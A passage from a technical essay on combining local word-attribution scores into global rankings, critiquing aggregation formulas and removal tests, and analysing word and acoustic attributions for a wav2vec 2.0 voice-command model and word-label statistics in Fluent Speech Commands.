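"The" accounts for half of the occurrences that mattered, but also for 98% of those that didn't, and the two nearly cancel. Nothing is subtracted for "sock", but it accounts for only a twentieth of the occurrences that mattered. For common words that rarely matter, q can be negative, which a probability cannot be, so Mor and colleagues then apply a smoothing step that makes the values valid without changing their order.

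The ranking depends on α, which the user picks. Setting α = 1 means assuming that Anchor never makes mistakes. The subtraction then disappears, and "the" ranks first again. In this example, "pause" ranks first for any α below about 0.95, so the top word doesn't depend much on the exact value.

The score still favours frequent words, though less crudely than the square root does. In a larger dataset with 1,000 word occurrences that mattered and 9,000 that did not, a word that mattered in 100 of 500 occurrences gets a q of 0.16, while a word that mattered in all 10 of its occurrences gets 0.02. This is reasonable for describing how the model usually behaves, but anyone looking for shortcuts would probably want to see the second word.

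### Penalising words that matter for several labels

Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, proposed both the average and a score that uses entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. The idea is that a word like "the", which gets some credit for every label, is not informative about any of them. In the notation of Mor and colleagues, the calculation has three steps:

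1. For each label, divide √A⁺(w, c) by the sum of √A⁺ for that word over all labels. This gives fractions h that add up to 1.
2. Compute the entropy H = −Σ h log h. It is zero if the word matters for only one label and largest if it matters equally for all of them.
3. Multiply √A⁺(w, c) by 1 − (H − H_min)/(H_max − H_min), where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any word.

Suppose there are two labels, "deactivate" and "decrease". If "the" mattered 10 times for each, its factor is 0 and it drops out of the ranking, as it should. If "pause" mattered only for "deactivate", it keeps its full score of 3 and comes first.

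But suppose that "pause" also mattered four times for "decrease". Its fractions are then 0.6 and 0.4, its factor is 0.03 and its score for "deactivate" falls to 0.09, below the score of 1 for "sock". The formula ranks "pause" low because the model links it to a second label, yet that second link is the one worth finding. The penalty is milder with more labels. With six labels, if "the" mattered equally for all of them, "pause" would keep 62% of its score. Still, a formula that favors words linked to a single label is an odd choice for finding words linked to the wrong label.

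Mor and colleagues found that the entropy weighting changed little in their data, because anchors usually belonged to at most one label and so most words had very low entropy.

### Two removal tests with opposite results

Both groups compared the formulas by removing highly ranked words from documents and measuring how much the probability of the predicted label fell, but they reached opposite conclusions about the average.

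Van der Linden and colleagues used LIME scores for two classifiers. One sorted 3,000 review sentences into positive and negative, and the other sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. The square-root formula did only slightly better than removing random words. The average and the entropy-weighted score did much better, with the average slightly ahead on reviews and the entropy-weighted score ahead on newsgroups.

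Mor and colleagues applied Anchor to tweets and Amazon reviews and took the top 20 words for each label. The average ranked last among the formulas they compared. The score q gave the steepest initial fall, but the square root and the entropy-weighted score performed about as well as q overall.

The models and explanation methods differed, but much of the disagreement probably comes from how each group removed words. Van der Linden and colleagues removed a fixed number of words from every document, starting with its highest-ranked word. If "sock" ranks first but a document doesn't contain it, the document loses the next-ranked word it does contain. This test therefore barely penalizes a ranking for putting a rare word first.

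Mor and colleagues removed only the words on the list and left documents without them unchanged. For a list of k words, they compute:

AOPC = (1/(k + 1)) × average over documents of Σ [probability of c in the original − probability with the top i words removed]

The sum runs from i = 1 to k. If "sock" occurs in one of 200 recordings, removing it can lower the average probability by at most 0.005, however strongly it affects that recording. A list of rare words will therefore score badly on this test, while a list of common words with small individual effects can score well. The first test doesn't penalize rare words in this way, and neither test is a neutral way to decide which formula is best.

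The words each score selects are more informative. For Amazon toy reviews that the model labelled as not spam, the share selected "narrower", "tipping", "mouths" and "files". The square root selected "not", "but", "it", "the" and "to", along with a few sensible words such as "broke". The score q selected "disappointment", "broke", "waste" and "price", though it also selected "not", "but" and "it". For positive tweets about the coronavirus, "corona" ranked in the top 20 by the square root but around 750th by q. Mor and colleagues use lists like these to argue that q is more useful than the square root, but they acknowledge that the removal test doesn't show the difference.

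### Adding top words to other documents

Mor and colleagues also wrote short sentences containing words from q's top ten for a label and appended each sentence to every document with the opposite label. They then repeated this with the top-ten word replaced by a similar one. If the model understood the sentences as a person would, the swap should make little difference.

| Added sentence (top word / replacement) | Top word | Replacement |
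|---|---|---|
| I was a bit (disappointed / unsatisfied) with this game's performance. | 32 | 2 |
| It is just a (small / usual) item. | 60 | 8 |
| This store contained (classic / board) games. | 52 | 0 |
| People should (support / back) others more. | 62 | 1 |
| I bought (hand / no word) sanitizers. | 44 | 2 |

The column heading in the paper labels these numbers as drops in accuracy, in percent, but the caption labels them as accuracy before and after the change. The heading must be right, because the first two sentences were appended to the same documents and so would have the same accuracy before the change, yet their numbers are 32 and 60. The text also mentions drops of about 50%. Over all eight sentences in the paper, accuracy fell by an average of 52% with the top word and 3.5% with the replacement. It is unclear whether these are percentages or percentage points, but the gap is large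 either way.

This is good evidence that the words at the top of q's list influence the model. That influence can be narrow, since "disappointed" had a large effect and "unsatisfied" almost none. But the test doesn't show that q is better than the other formulas, because Mor and colleagues picked the words and wrote the sentences by hand, and they did not run the same test on words from the other lists. At least two of the words, "hand" and "support", were also in the square root's top 20.

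### Stop words at the top of the list

Stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") still dominate the results in recent work. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) explained models that read scanned documents. For each document, they took the 1% of words with the largest scores, then counted how often each word was in this group for each label. Stop words dominated the lists for the model LayoutLMv3 on all five datasets they analysed this way.

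Saifullah and colleagues suspect that this is largely because stop words are frequent. Their procedure makes that explanation likely, because it counts how often a word is selected, which is the same as computing A⁺, and doesn't correct for how often the word appears.

The same doubt applies to their most interesting finding. In a collection of documents from the tobacco industry, "Tobacco", "Cigarette" and "Healthy" were among the top words for several unrelated document types. They suggest that the model may rely on quirks of the dataset. That is possible, but the words may also rank highly because they are common in the collection, and a raw count cannot separate the two explanations. Dividing each word's count by its number of occurrences would have helped. They also point out that such words are less worrying if the model mostly uses the image of the page, and two of their three best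 explanation methods indicated that it did for this collection.

Deleting stop words from the ranking, as Mor and colleagues do in some of their lists, is risky. In the sentiment model that Zhou and colleagues studied, stop words sometimes had more influence than strongly emotional words. Their scores tended to be positive, apparently because removing a stop word makes a sentence ungrammatical and the model rates ungrammatical sentences as more negative. Deleting stop words would be a serious mistake for voice commands, because standard lists often include "on", "off", "up" and "down", which carry much of a command's meaning.

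### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Averaging reduces random errors, so it makes sense to accept noisier scores for individual words if they will be averaged. To save time, Mor and colleagues let Anchor decide on each word with less evidence, which makes its individual decisions less certain. The resulting lists were usually as good as before or better on the removal test. The time saved matters because explaining a whole dataset is slow. Their first run of Anchor on 10,000 documents took almost two days. For the 3,793 test recordings of Fluent Speech Commands, assuming five words each, leave-one-out takes about 23,000 runs of the model and LIME with 1,000 copies takes 3.8 million.

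Averaging does not remove systematic errors. If the aligner regularly starts "the" too early, so that the word's score includes part of the effect of "up", the average over a thousand commands will be very precise but will still include that error.

What replaces the missing input can cause this kind of error. In *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026) combined leave-one-out scores to decide which channels of a multi-channel signal to keep. In artificial data with 20 useful and 20 useless channels, they found only 4 of the useful ones when they replaced the missing channel with zeros, but 19 when they replaced it with an average signal. Neither version picked a useless channel. On four real datasets, however, classifiers trained on the selected channels were slightly more accurate with zeros (68.9% on average) than with the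 average signal (66.5%). So no replacement is always safe, and combining more recordings does not make up for a bad one.

### Positive and negative scores that cancel

A word may raise a label's probability in some recordings and lower it in others. If it scores +0.6 in half of the recordings and −0.6 in the other half, its mean score is 0, and it ranks below a word that scores +0.05 every time. The mean of its absolute scores is 0.6, which would rank it far above the other word.

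But with absolute values, noise no longer cancels. If an irrelevant word's scores are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, their mean absolute value is about 0.08, and adding more recordings doesn't reduce it. The word then ranks above a word that reliably scores +0.05. Absolute values also don't distinguish words that support a label from words that count against it. All the formulas that van der Linden and colleagues tested on LIME scores use absolute values, so they share this problem.

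Serramazza and colleagues compute both the absolute value of the mean and the mean of the absolute values, and keep only the channels that are high on both. This is sensible for discarding data but too strict for finding faults in a model, because it can exclude words with large effects in both directions, which are worth checking. Showing both numbers and checking the words for which they differ most would be more useful.

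Positive and negative scores can cancel even within a single word. Saifullah and colleagues scored a word's text and its position on the page separately. In one budget document, some words had strongly positive scores for their text and negative scores for their position, so their totals were close to zero. Adding up the scores of small pieces of a spoken word carries the same risk.

### Words that matter only in some sentences

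The mean can also mislead when a word's effect varies between recordings. Suppose that "switch" is a shortcut for "activate", and leave-one-out gives it a score of 0 in 90 recordings that also contain "on" and 0.9 in 10 recordings that do not. Its mean score is 0.09, which looks negligible even though the shortcut is strong in the recordings without "on".

Making separate lists for different kinds of sentence can bring such words back. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, for a model that decides whether a customer in a chat is a person or an AI. They grouped pieces of text by dialogue act, meaning what the customer is doing, such as stating a preference for a hotel's location. They then listed the influential words for each act and, for a given message, combined the lists for the acts it contained.

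On Mor and colleagues' removal test, these lists beat a single list for the whole dataset, for both datasets, both labels and both formulas they tried, one of which was adapted from q. One reason is that a list chosen to suit a message shares more words with it, and the test is affected only by words that the message contains. The test therefore understates how well the single list describes the model, but that list was clearly less useful for understanding individual messages.

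For voice commands, an obvious way to group word scores is by object, so that "pause" in commands about music gets a separate mean from "pause" in other commands. With only 248 sentences, one could even compute a mean for every word in every sentence. Finer groups leave fewer recordings for each mean.

*TOPEX* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2023) groups words instead of sentences. It adds up word scores by topic, so that "tasty", "burgers" and "fries" all count towards food. The shorter list makes it easier to compare two models, but a topic that contained both "pause" and "stop" could hide a fault that affects only "pause".

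### Combinations and missing words

A ranking of single words can't show that two words work together. One can measure this by silencing them separately and then together:

interaction = f(x) − f(x without i) − f(x without j) + f(x without i and j)

For "louder" and "up" in the earlier example, the interaction is 0.98 − 0.98 − 0.98 + 0.10 = −0.88. The negative value means that the words are substitutes. If the prediction had required both words, so that silencing either one lowered the probability to 0.10, the interaction would have been +0.88.

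Mor and colleagues left word combinations for future work because there are so many possible combinations. Voice commands are an easier case because a vocabulary of 124 words has 7,626 possible pairs, most of which never occur together, and scoring every word and pair in a five-word command takes only 16 runs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the model's attention links to score pairs of words and pairs of longer phrases in text, alongside single words.

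A model may choose a label because a word is absent, which is harder to detect because an absent word has no segment to silence. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) tests this with sentences whose label depends only on whether they contain the name "John". For the "no John" label, the average explanation was flatter than usual. The highest scores tended to fall on words at the start and end of the sentence and around the place where the name would have been, though none of these words determined the label.

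This could easily happen with voice commands, for example if a model predicts "activate" unless the command contains "off". The ranking for "deactivate" would then correctly put "off" at the top, but the ranking for "activate" would still list 15 words, even though no particular word leads to that prediction.

### Stating a rule and checking it

Zhou and colleagues propose replacing the average with an explicit rule about the scores. A rule names a group of words and predicts a range for their scores, like the earlier one about words more positive than "memorable". They judge it by three measures:

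- *Coverage* is the fraction of all words in the data that the rule applies to.
- *Validity* is how often the score of such a word falls in the predicted range.
- *Sharpness* is 1 minus the chance that the score of a random word would fall in that range.

The rule about "memorable" had a coverage of 1.6% and a sharpness of 99.8%, so it was precise but almost always wrong. Widening the range until the rule was usually right cut its sharpness to 28.6%. A single average doesn't reveal this trade-off because it doesn't show how far the scores spread around it.

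The share from the start of this section is really the validity of a simple rule, "this word matters whenever it occurs". Reporting its coverage as well would solve most of the trouble with rare and common words. In the invented example, the three words occur 213 times in all:

| Word | Validity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| the | 5% | 94% |
| pause | 75% | 6% |
| sock | 100% | 0.5% |

Showing both numbers would help readers avoid mistaking "sock" for an important word or "the" for a reliable one, and would remove the need to choose a formula that combines the two numbers.

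Zhou and colleagues also tested how well word averages predict new scores. For a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing, they computed each word's average LIME score over 500 examples and predicted that its future scores would fall in a range around that average. In about 40,000 new examples, 82.3% of the words had a predicted range, and their scores fell within it 84.4% of the time. Eleven handwritten rules covered every word and were right 90.0% of the time, with almost the same sharpness. The averages amounted to more than 2,000 separate rules, too many for a person to make sense of.

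Word averages should work better for voice commands than for question matching. Whether two questions match depends on both of them, so a word's score changes with its context, and many words in the new questions hadn't appeared in the first 500. Fluent Speech Commands, by contrast, has a tiny vocabulary and reuses the same sentences.

Even the handwritten rules were not very informative. For the sentiment model, nine rules were right 89.4% of the time on new data, but their ranges were so wide that random scores would have been right about 75% of the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that scores for single words may be too limited to describe such a model well.

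Another option is to keep a few complete explanations and discard the rest. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) selects a small set of local explanations to maximize the number of examples for which at least one predicts the model's output to within a chosen error. Five were often enough to replace hundreds. The method needs explanations that can make predictions for new examples, such as LIME's linear formula. A list of leave-one-out scores can't do this without further assumptions.

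Writing rules takes more work than computing averages. Zhou and colleagues spent about three hours writing each set of rules, with software that tuned the ranges. For a vocabulary of 124 words, much of this could be automated by generating one rule per word and label and printing its validity and coverage beside the mean.

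## Observation: the word rankings of a voice-command model

The word ranking that Pastor and colleagues published for voice commands shows only averages, without counts. This makes its most suspicious entry, the link between "pause" and "decrease", hard to interpret.

### Fifteen words for six actions

The model, wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned on Fluent Speech Commands, classifies each command as one of six actions: activate, deactivate, increase, decrease, bring and change language. The researchers ran it on all 3,793 test recordings and scored each word's contribution to the predicted action. They dropped words that occurred fewer than five times and averaged the scores of each remaining word separately for each action. The published chart shows the 15 words with the highest averages, coloured by action.

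Speakers use four of the words to ask for more of something ("increase", "up", "more" and "louder") and five to ask for less ("less", "cooler", "quiet", "quieter" and "softer"). They use "off", "stop" and "pause" to end something and "resume" to restart it. "Newspaper" and "sock" are things to fetch. "Sock" is singular because the researchers converted plural nouns to singular before averaging, so "light" and "lights" also count as one word. The researchers did not mention this step in their 2023 preprint.

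The list contains no filler words such as "the", which is encouraging. It includes "off" but not "on". A model that predicts "activate" unless it detects a word like "off" would produce this pattern, but so would a model that can predict "activate" from either "on" or another word in the same command.

The list also changed between versions of the paper. In the preprint, Pastor and colleagues named "language" among the top words, linked to "change language", but it is not among the published 15. This may be because of the scoring method. The preprint used only leave-one-out, while the published paper also uses LIME and does not specify which method produced the chart. Both links for "pause" appear in both versions, but this adds little evidence because the test recordings are the same and the model probably is too.

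### "Newspaper" is less sensible than it looks

Pastor and colleagues give "cooler" and "newspaper" as examples of plausible links because "cooler" goes only with the action "decrease" and "newspaper" only with "bring". "Cooler" passes the swap test that Wang and Culotta used for film reviews. Replacing it with "warmer" in "make it cooler" changes the action from "decrease" to "increase".

"Newspaper" fails the same test. Replacing it with "socks" in "bring me the newspaper" changes the object, but the action is still "bring". A person asked which word gives the action would pick the verb, yet no fetching verb, such as "bring" or "get", is in the top 15. "Newspaper" scores so highly that the probability of "bring" must usually fall sharply when the word is silenced, even though the verb is still audible.

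So the model seems to infer the action partly from the object. This works as long as every command in the dataset that mentions a newspaper is a request to fetch it. The link is spurious by the definition used for "Spielberg", and it is a shortcut if the model relies on it. One could test this by replacing "lights" with "newspaper" in "turn off the lights". The new command makes no sense, but a model that relies on the verb phrase should still predict "deactivate".

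### Looking for words with two colours

Pastor and colleagues suggest using the chart for debugging by looking for words it links to more than one label. They give "pause" as an example but do not investigate what caused its link to "decrease".

This is a reasonable way to find words that the model confuses, but it is poor at finding shortcuts. The researchers computed scores only for the predicted label, so a word gets a bar for a wrong action only when the model wrongly predicts that action. Most shortcuts give the right answer on test data that resembles the training data, so they never produce a second colour. "Newspaper", for example, has one colour and looks fine, but a word such as "music" could properly have several, since people turn music on, off, up and down.

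A list of the misclassified recordings would show the confusion between "deactivate" and "decrease" with much less work, but the attribution scores also show which part of each recording the wrong prediction depended on. If "music" had the high score for "decrease" in those recordings, that would suggest a quite different fault.

### How many recordings are behind the link

The minimum of five occurrences applies to each word overall, not to each word-label pair. If the model labels 39 recordings of "pause" correctly and one as "decrease", the word meets the minimum, but its bar for "decrease" is based on a single recording.

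The model's accuracy gives a rough idea of how many errors to expect. Pastor and colleagues took their model from SUPERB, a public benchmark for speech models. It is probably the SUPERB version of wav2vec 2.0 that ferret's example code loads, which was trained on the same commands. Hugging Face's *Wav2Vec2-Base for Intent Classification* page lists that model's test accuracy as 92.35%. If a recording counts as correct only when all three slots are right, the model got about 290 of the 3,793 recordings wrong. The best model in the original 2019 paper got about 46 wrong.

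Lugosch and colleagues had each speaker record every wording twice, so the ten test speakers provide at most 20 recordings of any wording. If "pause" occurs in two wordings, there are at most 40 recordings of it. At the average error rate, the model would misclassify about three of these, and some of the errors would be in the object or location instead of the action. Errors are rarely spread evenly, so the true number could be higher. But the bar for "decrease" could easily come from one to three recordings.

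Scoring only the predicted label also limits the scores for "decrease" to recordings in which that label was already likely. Suppose that in the 39 correct recordings, silencing "pause" raises the probability of "decrease" from 0.01 to 0.20, because the recording no longer indicates which action to choose. Each would give "pause" a score of −0.19 for "decrease", but the chart leaves these scores out. In the one misclassified recording, the score is 0.60.

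| Recordings used to score "pause" for "decrease" | Number | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Only those labelled "decrease" | 1 | 0.60 |
| All those containing "pause" | 40 | −0.17 |

In this invented example, "pause" nearly always lowers the probability of "decrease", but the chart would show a large positive link. Including every recording would require no extra runs, because each run of the model already gives a probability for all six actions.

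The chart's design may exaggerate the problem further. Its axis extends to 1.5, but a mean leave-one-out score cannot exceed 1, so the bars for different actions are probably stacked end to end. If "pause" averages 0.90 for "deactivate" and 0.60 for "decrease", its stacked bar reaches 1.50, which is longer than the bar for a word that averages 0.95 for one action. If the researchers also used this total to choose the top 15, words with an occasional error were more likely to be included.

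### Four explanations for "pause"

The model may have learned a shortcut from "pause" to "decrease". It may have mistaken "pause" for a similar-sounding word. A few recordings may be unusual. Or silencing "pause" may have disrupted the model and made the word seem more important than it was.

An unfamiliar sentence or a foreign accent is unlikely to be the cause, because the test set has no new wordings and Arora and colleagues found that all its speakers are native English speakers.

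Similar sound is a plausible explanation because speech models do confuse words that sound alike, such as "bathroom" and "bedroom". In many accents, "pause" has the same vowel as the first syllable of "softer", a natural word for lowering the volume. The two could be harder to tell apart if a speaker clips the start or end of "pause".

The model labelled the original recording "decrease" before any masking, so the error is real, but masking could distort how much of it is attributed to "pause". This would be a serious problem if "pause" is all or nearly all of the command. Silencing it would then leave an almost empty recording, and the word's score would depend on which action the model predicts for silence. Several other words in the top 15, such as "stop", "louder" and "quieter", can also be commands on their own, so the ranking may partly reflect how short the commands are.

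Four checks would help separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Errors on "pause" | "Pause" put into other commands | A different mask | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned shortcut | Several speakers | Moves them towards "decrease" | Score stays high | Link usually returns |
| Similar sound | Several speakers, or those who pronounce it alike | Moves them towards "decrease", as do words that sound like it | Score stays high | Link often returns |
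| Unusual recordings | One or two recordings | A clear "pause" has no effect | Score may stay high | Link comes and goes |
| Masking artefact | Any number | No consistent effect | Score changes a lot | Depends on how the model handles gaps |

Counting the recordings is the easiest check and should come first. Each speaker said each wording twice, so the two takes can be compared directly. If the model gets one take right and the other wrong, the cause is something about the recording, since the words and the speaker are the same. If it gets both takes wrong for most speakers, the model has a general problem with "pause".

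Another test could put "pause" into other commands, for example by replacing "stop" in "stop the music" with "pause" spoken by the same person. The correct action is still "deactivate", so a shift in the model's prediction towards "decrease" would suggest that the word itself is responsible. Splicing the audio may also affect the prediction, so the comparison should be with a recording in which "stop" is replaced by another take of "stop" from the same speaker. A speech synthesiser could supply more voices, as well as rhymes such as "claws". If "claws" also shifts the prediction towards "decrease", the sound is probably responsible, but if only "pause" does, a learned link to that particular word is more likely.

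Masking the word with low-level noise or with background sound from the same recording would show whether its score depends on total silence. Sailor and colleagues located the edited word about equally well with silence, noise and music, but they studied transcription and used longer recordings. Results could differ for very short commands.

Retraining the model from a different random starting point would show whether the link comes from the data or from one trained model. Comparing it with other models would also be useful, because a confusion that affects a few recordings in a model with 92% accuracy may well not occur in one with 99%. In *Towards Comprehensive Subgroup Performance Analysis in Speech Models*, Koudounas, Pastor and Attanasio found that models with similar overall accuracy can differ considerably on particular subgroups of recordings. Their models differed in size, architecture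 or pre-training, so this is only indirect evidence about retraining the same one.

The simplest explanation for the published evidence is that the model misclassified a few recordings, perhaps because of similar-sounding words. One coloured bar is not enough evidence that the model learned a shortcut. Anyone with the model's predictions could do the counting check in minutes, because the dataset's files list the transcript and correct slots for every recording.

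### Noise, speed, pitch and room

A word ranking contains only words, so it cannot show whether a model uses the silence before a command, the hum of a fridge, the speaker's voice or the echo of a kitchen. If a model used one of these to choose an action, the ranking would still list the 15 highest-scoring words.

Pastor and colleagues address this with a second set of scores, which they call paralinguistic attributions. They change one property of the whole recording in several steps, measure how far the probability of the predicted label falls at each step, and average the falls. The changes are:

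- *Speed:* they shorten the recording to between 95% and 55% of its length, or lengthen it to between 105% and 145%, in steps of 5 percentage points.
- *Pitch:* they raise or lower it by up to five semitones, in half-semitone steps.
- *Noise:* they add white noise at 11 levels, from 40 decibels quieter than the speech to almost as loud as the speech.
- *Reverberation:* they simulate five rooms, with dimensions between 3 and 7 metres and walls that absorb little sound.

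The averages over the Fluent Speech Commands test set are:

| Change to the recording | Action | Object | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Reverberation | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Faster | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Slower | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Lower pitch | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Higher pitch | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Noise has the largest effect on all three slots, followed by reverberation. Similarly, *PolySpeech-100* (2026), a benchmark covering more than 100 languages and dialects, reports that language models that accept speech were generally more robust to changes in speed than to noise.

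The sizes of the averages are harder to interpret, because they depend on how severe the changes are. Pastor and colleagues reported a noise average of 0.59 for the action slot in the preprint and 0.37 in the published version, while the reverberation average was 0.27 in both. They probably changed the noise levels. Including more faint noise levels lowers the average without making the model more robust. The table therefore shows that these amounts of noise did more damage than these changes in pitch, but it doesn't establish that noise matters three times as much as pitch.

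Across the dataset, noise affects location less than the other two slots, but "Turn up the bedroom heat" is again unrepresentative. Noise lowered the probability of its location by 0.60 on average, more than for the other two slots, and the location was the first prediction to fail as the noise got louder. Location is probably the least affected slot across the dataset because many commands name no room. Their correct location is "none", which a model can still predict when noise obscures the words.

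Playing the recording of this command at almost twice the normal speed sharply lowered the probability of "increase". The researchers suspect that the opening words had become almost unintelligible. If so, the probability fell because the model could no longer recognize the words it needed, not because it was using speaking rate to choose the action.

The same problem applies to the noise scores. A fall in probability shows that the model is sensitive to noise, but not that it uses noise as a cue. With a recording shortcut, a particular background sound would raise the probability of one label, whatever the speaker said. Finding such a shortcut requires recording which label becomes more probable when the background changes, which the averages leave out.

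A more direct test is to silence every word and keep only the pauses and the ends of the recording. If the model predicts the action better than it does from a fully silent recording of the same length, it is using information from outside the words.

A shortcut based on the room or microphone is unlikely in Fluent Speech Commands. Lugosch and colleagues gave every speaker all the phrases in random order, so each person's voice and equipment should occur with every action about equally often. Recording length is a more likely cue, since a command to fetch something probably takes longer to say than "louder". Silencing words does not change the recording's length, so the word scores would not reveal this cue either.

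The speaker's voice still affects the model's accuracy. Arora and colleagues made a new test set whose unseen speakers matched the overall mix of ages, genders, native languages and levels of fluency. One model from the original 2019 paper was 99.1% accurate on the standard test set and 94.2% accurate on the new one. They also found that Google's speech recogniser had a word error rate of 27.8% for non-native speakers in the dataset and 10.8% for native speakers. A ranking based on the standard test set describes the model's behaviour with native speakers, and a ranking made with other speakers could link different words to the wrong actions.

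### Emotion in the voice

Properties of the voice matter more for emotion than for commands, since people can say the same words happily or sadly. Pastor and colleagues give two examples from IEMOCAP that a wav2vec 2.0 model labelled correctly. The numbers are again average falls in the probability of the label:

| Recording | Faster | Slower | Lower pitch | Higher pitch | Reverberation | Noise |
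|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's really romantic" (happy) | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| "What am I gonna do, huh?" (sad) | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.09 |

These effects are far larger than those of any single word. The highest word score was 0.24 in the happy example and 0.20 (for "huh") in the sad one, so a word ranking for this model would leave out most of what its predictions depend on.

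Lowering the pitch of the happy recording by only half a semitone, or about 3% in frequency, cut the probability of "happy" from 0.95 to 0.33. Lowering it by five semitones cut the probability to 0.02, and the model's top label became "neutral". Because such a small change had such a large effect, part of the drop may come from other traces that pitch-shifting software leaves in the sound. The researchers plan to study how much their results depend on the audio software. However, raising the pitch would leave similar traces, and it lowered the probability by only 0.26 on average, so the traces are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

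The sad recording is harder to explain. The researchers consider its sensitivity to speed plausible because speaking rate helps to convey sadness. But sad speech is usually slow, so slowing the recording should not make it seem less sad. Doing so lowered the probability of "sad" by 0.81, almost as much as speeding it up did. The model may be reacting to any departure from the normal timing of speech, or to the processing itself.

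To see whether the two examples were typical, they averaged the changes over 50 recordings that the model labelled "happy" and 50 that it labelled "sad". The "happy" predictions were sensitive to pitch and speed, especially faster speeds. The "sad" predictions were sensitive to speed but hardly to pitch. Raising the pitch lowered the probability of "sad" slightly, and lowering the pitch raised it slightly, as one would expect if the model associates a low voice with sadness.

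These are still explanations of a fairly inaccurate model. Hugging Face's *Wav2Vec2-Base for Emotion Recognition* page lists the SUPERB version's accuracy as 63.4% on the part of IEMOCAP that the researchers used. If they used the same model, more than a third of the predictions that the scores explain were wrong.

Reverberation provides the clearest evidence that this model depends on recording conditions. Adding it removed almost all of the label's probability in both examples, and the model's prediction for the happy recording changed to "neutral". The simulated rooms were meant to resemble an ordinary office or home, where a listener would easily recognise laughter. These results do not prove that the model learned a shortcut, because the researchers do not show that it uses the sound of a room to choose between emotions. But a system that worked on these recordings could fail in a living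 room, and a list of words would not reveal the problem.

Comparing recordings of the same words avoids damaging the audio. Peng and Nuchged (*Represented but Ignored*, 2026) tested four audio-capable language models on pairs of recordings in which one speaker says the same or nearly the same words with a different intonation or emotion. In eight of the 11 combinations of model and dataset they examined, they could read the correct category, such as question or statement, from the model's later layers. In seven of those eight, the model's answers were still worse than when it received a transcript with the tone of voice written in. Finding a cue inside a model therefore does not show that the model makes full use of it.

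Fluent Speech Commands would allow a similar comparison without editing, because many people recorded the same sentences with different voices and equipment. If the model labels "pause" correctly for eight of the ten test speakers but labels it "decrease" for the other two, the difference must come from how those two said or recorded it.

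## Corpus statistics: the word-label links in the training data

Attribution scores describe a trained model. The word-label links it could have learned are in its training transcripts and labels, and anyone can count these links without running a model.

### Three ways to count

The simplest measure is the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label:

share(w, k) = (occurrences of w in recordings with label k) / (all occurrences of w)

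A share means little until one compares it with the label's base rate, which is how common the label is overall. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) makes this comparison:

PMI(w, k) = log₂ [share(w, k) / base rate of k]

A PMI of 0 means the label is as common with the word as it is overall, and each additional unit doubles the label's frequency with the word. If a set of voice commands has six equally common actions, each has a base rate of 1/6. A word that occurs only in "increase" commands then has a PMI of log₂ 6, or about 2.6, with that label.

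A word that occurs only once also has a share of 1 and a PMI of 2.6, so rare words crowd the top of the list, just as they do in a plain average of attribution scores. Researchers who ranked words by PMI dealt with this by choosing arbitrary minimum counts, as Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) note in *Competency Problems*. They use a z-test instead, which takes the number of occurrences n into account:

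z = (share − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p₀ is the share expected by chance, and z is the number of standard deviations between the observed share and p₀. If a word appears in 40 recordings that all have the same label, and that label's base rate is 1/6, z is 0.833/0.059, or about 14.

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). They tested all 28,000 words and, even with a strict correction for running so many tests, found far more linked words than one would expect from PMI. The two words with the highest z for "neutral" were "for" and "to".

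Such words rank highly because z measures how strong the evidence for a link is, which is different from how strong the link is. The following invented words come from a dataset with three equally common labels:

| Word | Occurrences | Share | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 10,000 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 5.7 |
| Rare word | 5 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 3.2 |

With 28,000 words to test, a word needs a z of about 5 to pass, so only the common word passes, even though its link to the label is tiny. More words also pass when there is more data from the same source. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer significant words in a random sample of about a quarter of SNLI than in the full dataset, so the number of flagged words is a poor way to compare datasets. Listing the share, the count and z together is safer.

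### Forty recordings of one sentence

The z-test assumes that the occurrences are independent. In Fluent Speech Commands they are far from independent, because about 121 recordings share each sentence. If the 40 recordings in the example are all readings of one sentence, someone chose its wording and label only once, so n is 1 and z falls from 14 to 2.2.

A z of 2.2 for a single sentence overstates the evidence, because the formula relies on an approximation that needs a large n. A z of 2.2 would normally mean a probability of just over 1%, but a single sentence has a one in six chance of carrying any particular label. With few sentences, it is better to calculate the probability directly, as (1/6)ᵐ for m sentences that all have the same label. To pass at the 1% level after correcting for 124 words, a word needs at least six such sentences. Commands in the dataset are mostly three to five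 words long, so the average word occurs in roughly eight sentences. Words like "the" pull that average up, so many other words must occur in fewer than six.

Counting recordings instead of sentences inflates z by a factor of about 11, the square root of 121. The number of recordings still matters because a model that trains on 121 recordings of one sentence has many chances to learn a link from it.

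### What happens with new sentences

Arora and colleagues tested this directly. Every sentence in the original test set also occurs in training, so they re-split the dataset to keep some sentences out of training. For the "unseen" set, they matched the mix of intents and sentence lengths to the training data. For the "challenge" set, they also minimised its overlap with the training data in words and pairs of neighbouring words. They then trained four versions of the 2019 network by Lugosch and colleagues, each using pre-training to a different extent.

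| Test set | Sentences also in training | Speakers also in training | Accuracy of the four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 0% | 96.8–99.1% |
| Unseen sentences | 0% | 100% | 78.1–88.3% |
| Challenge sentences | 0% | 100% | 68.2–78.3% |

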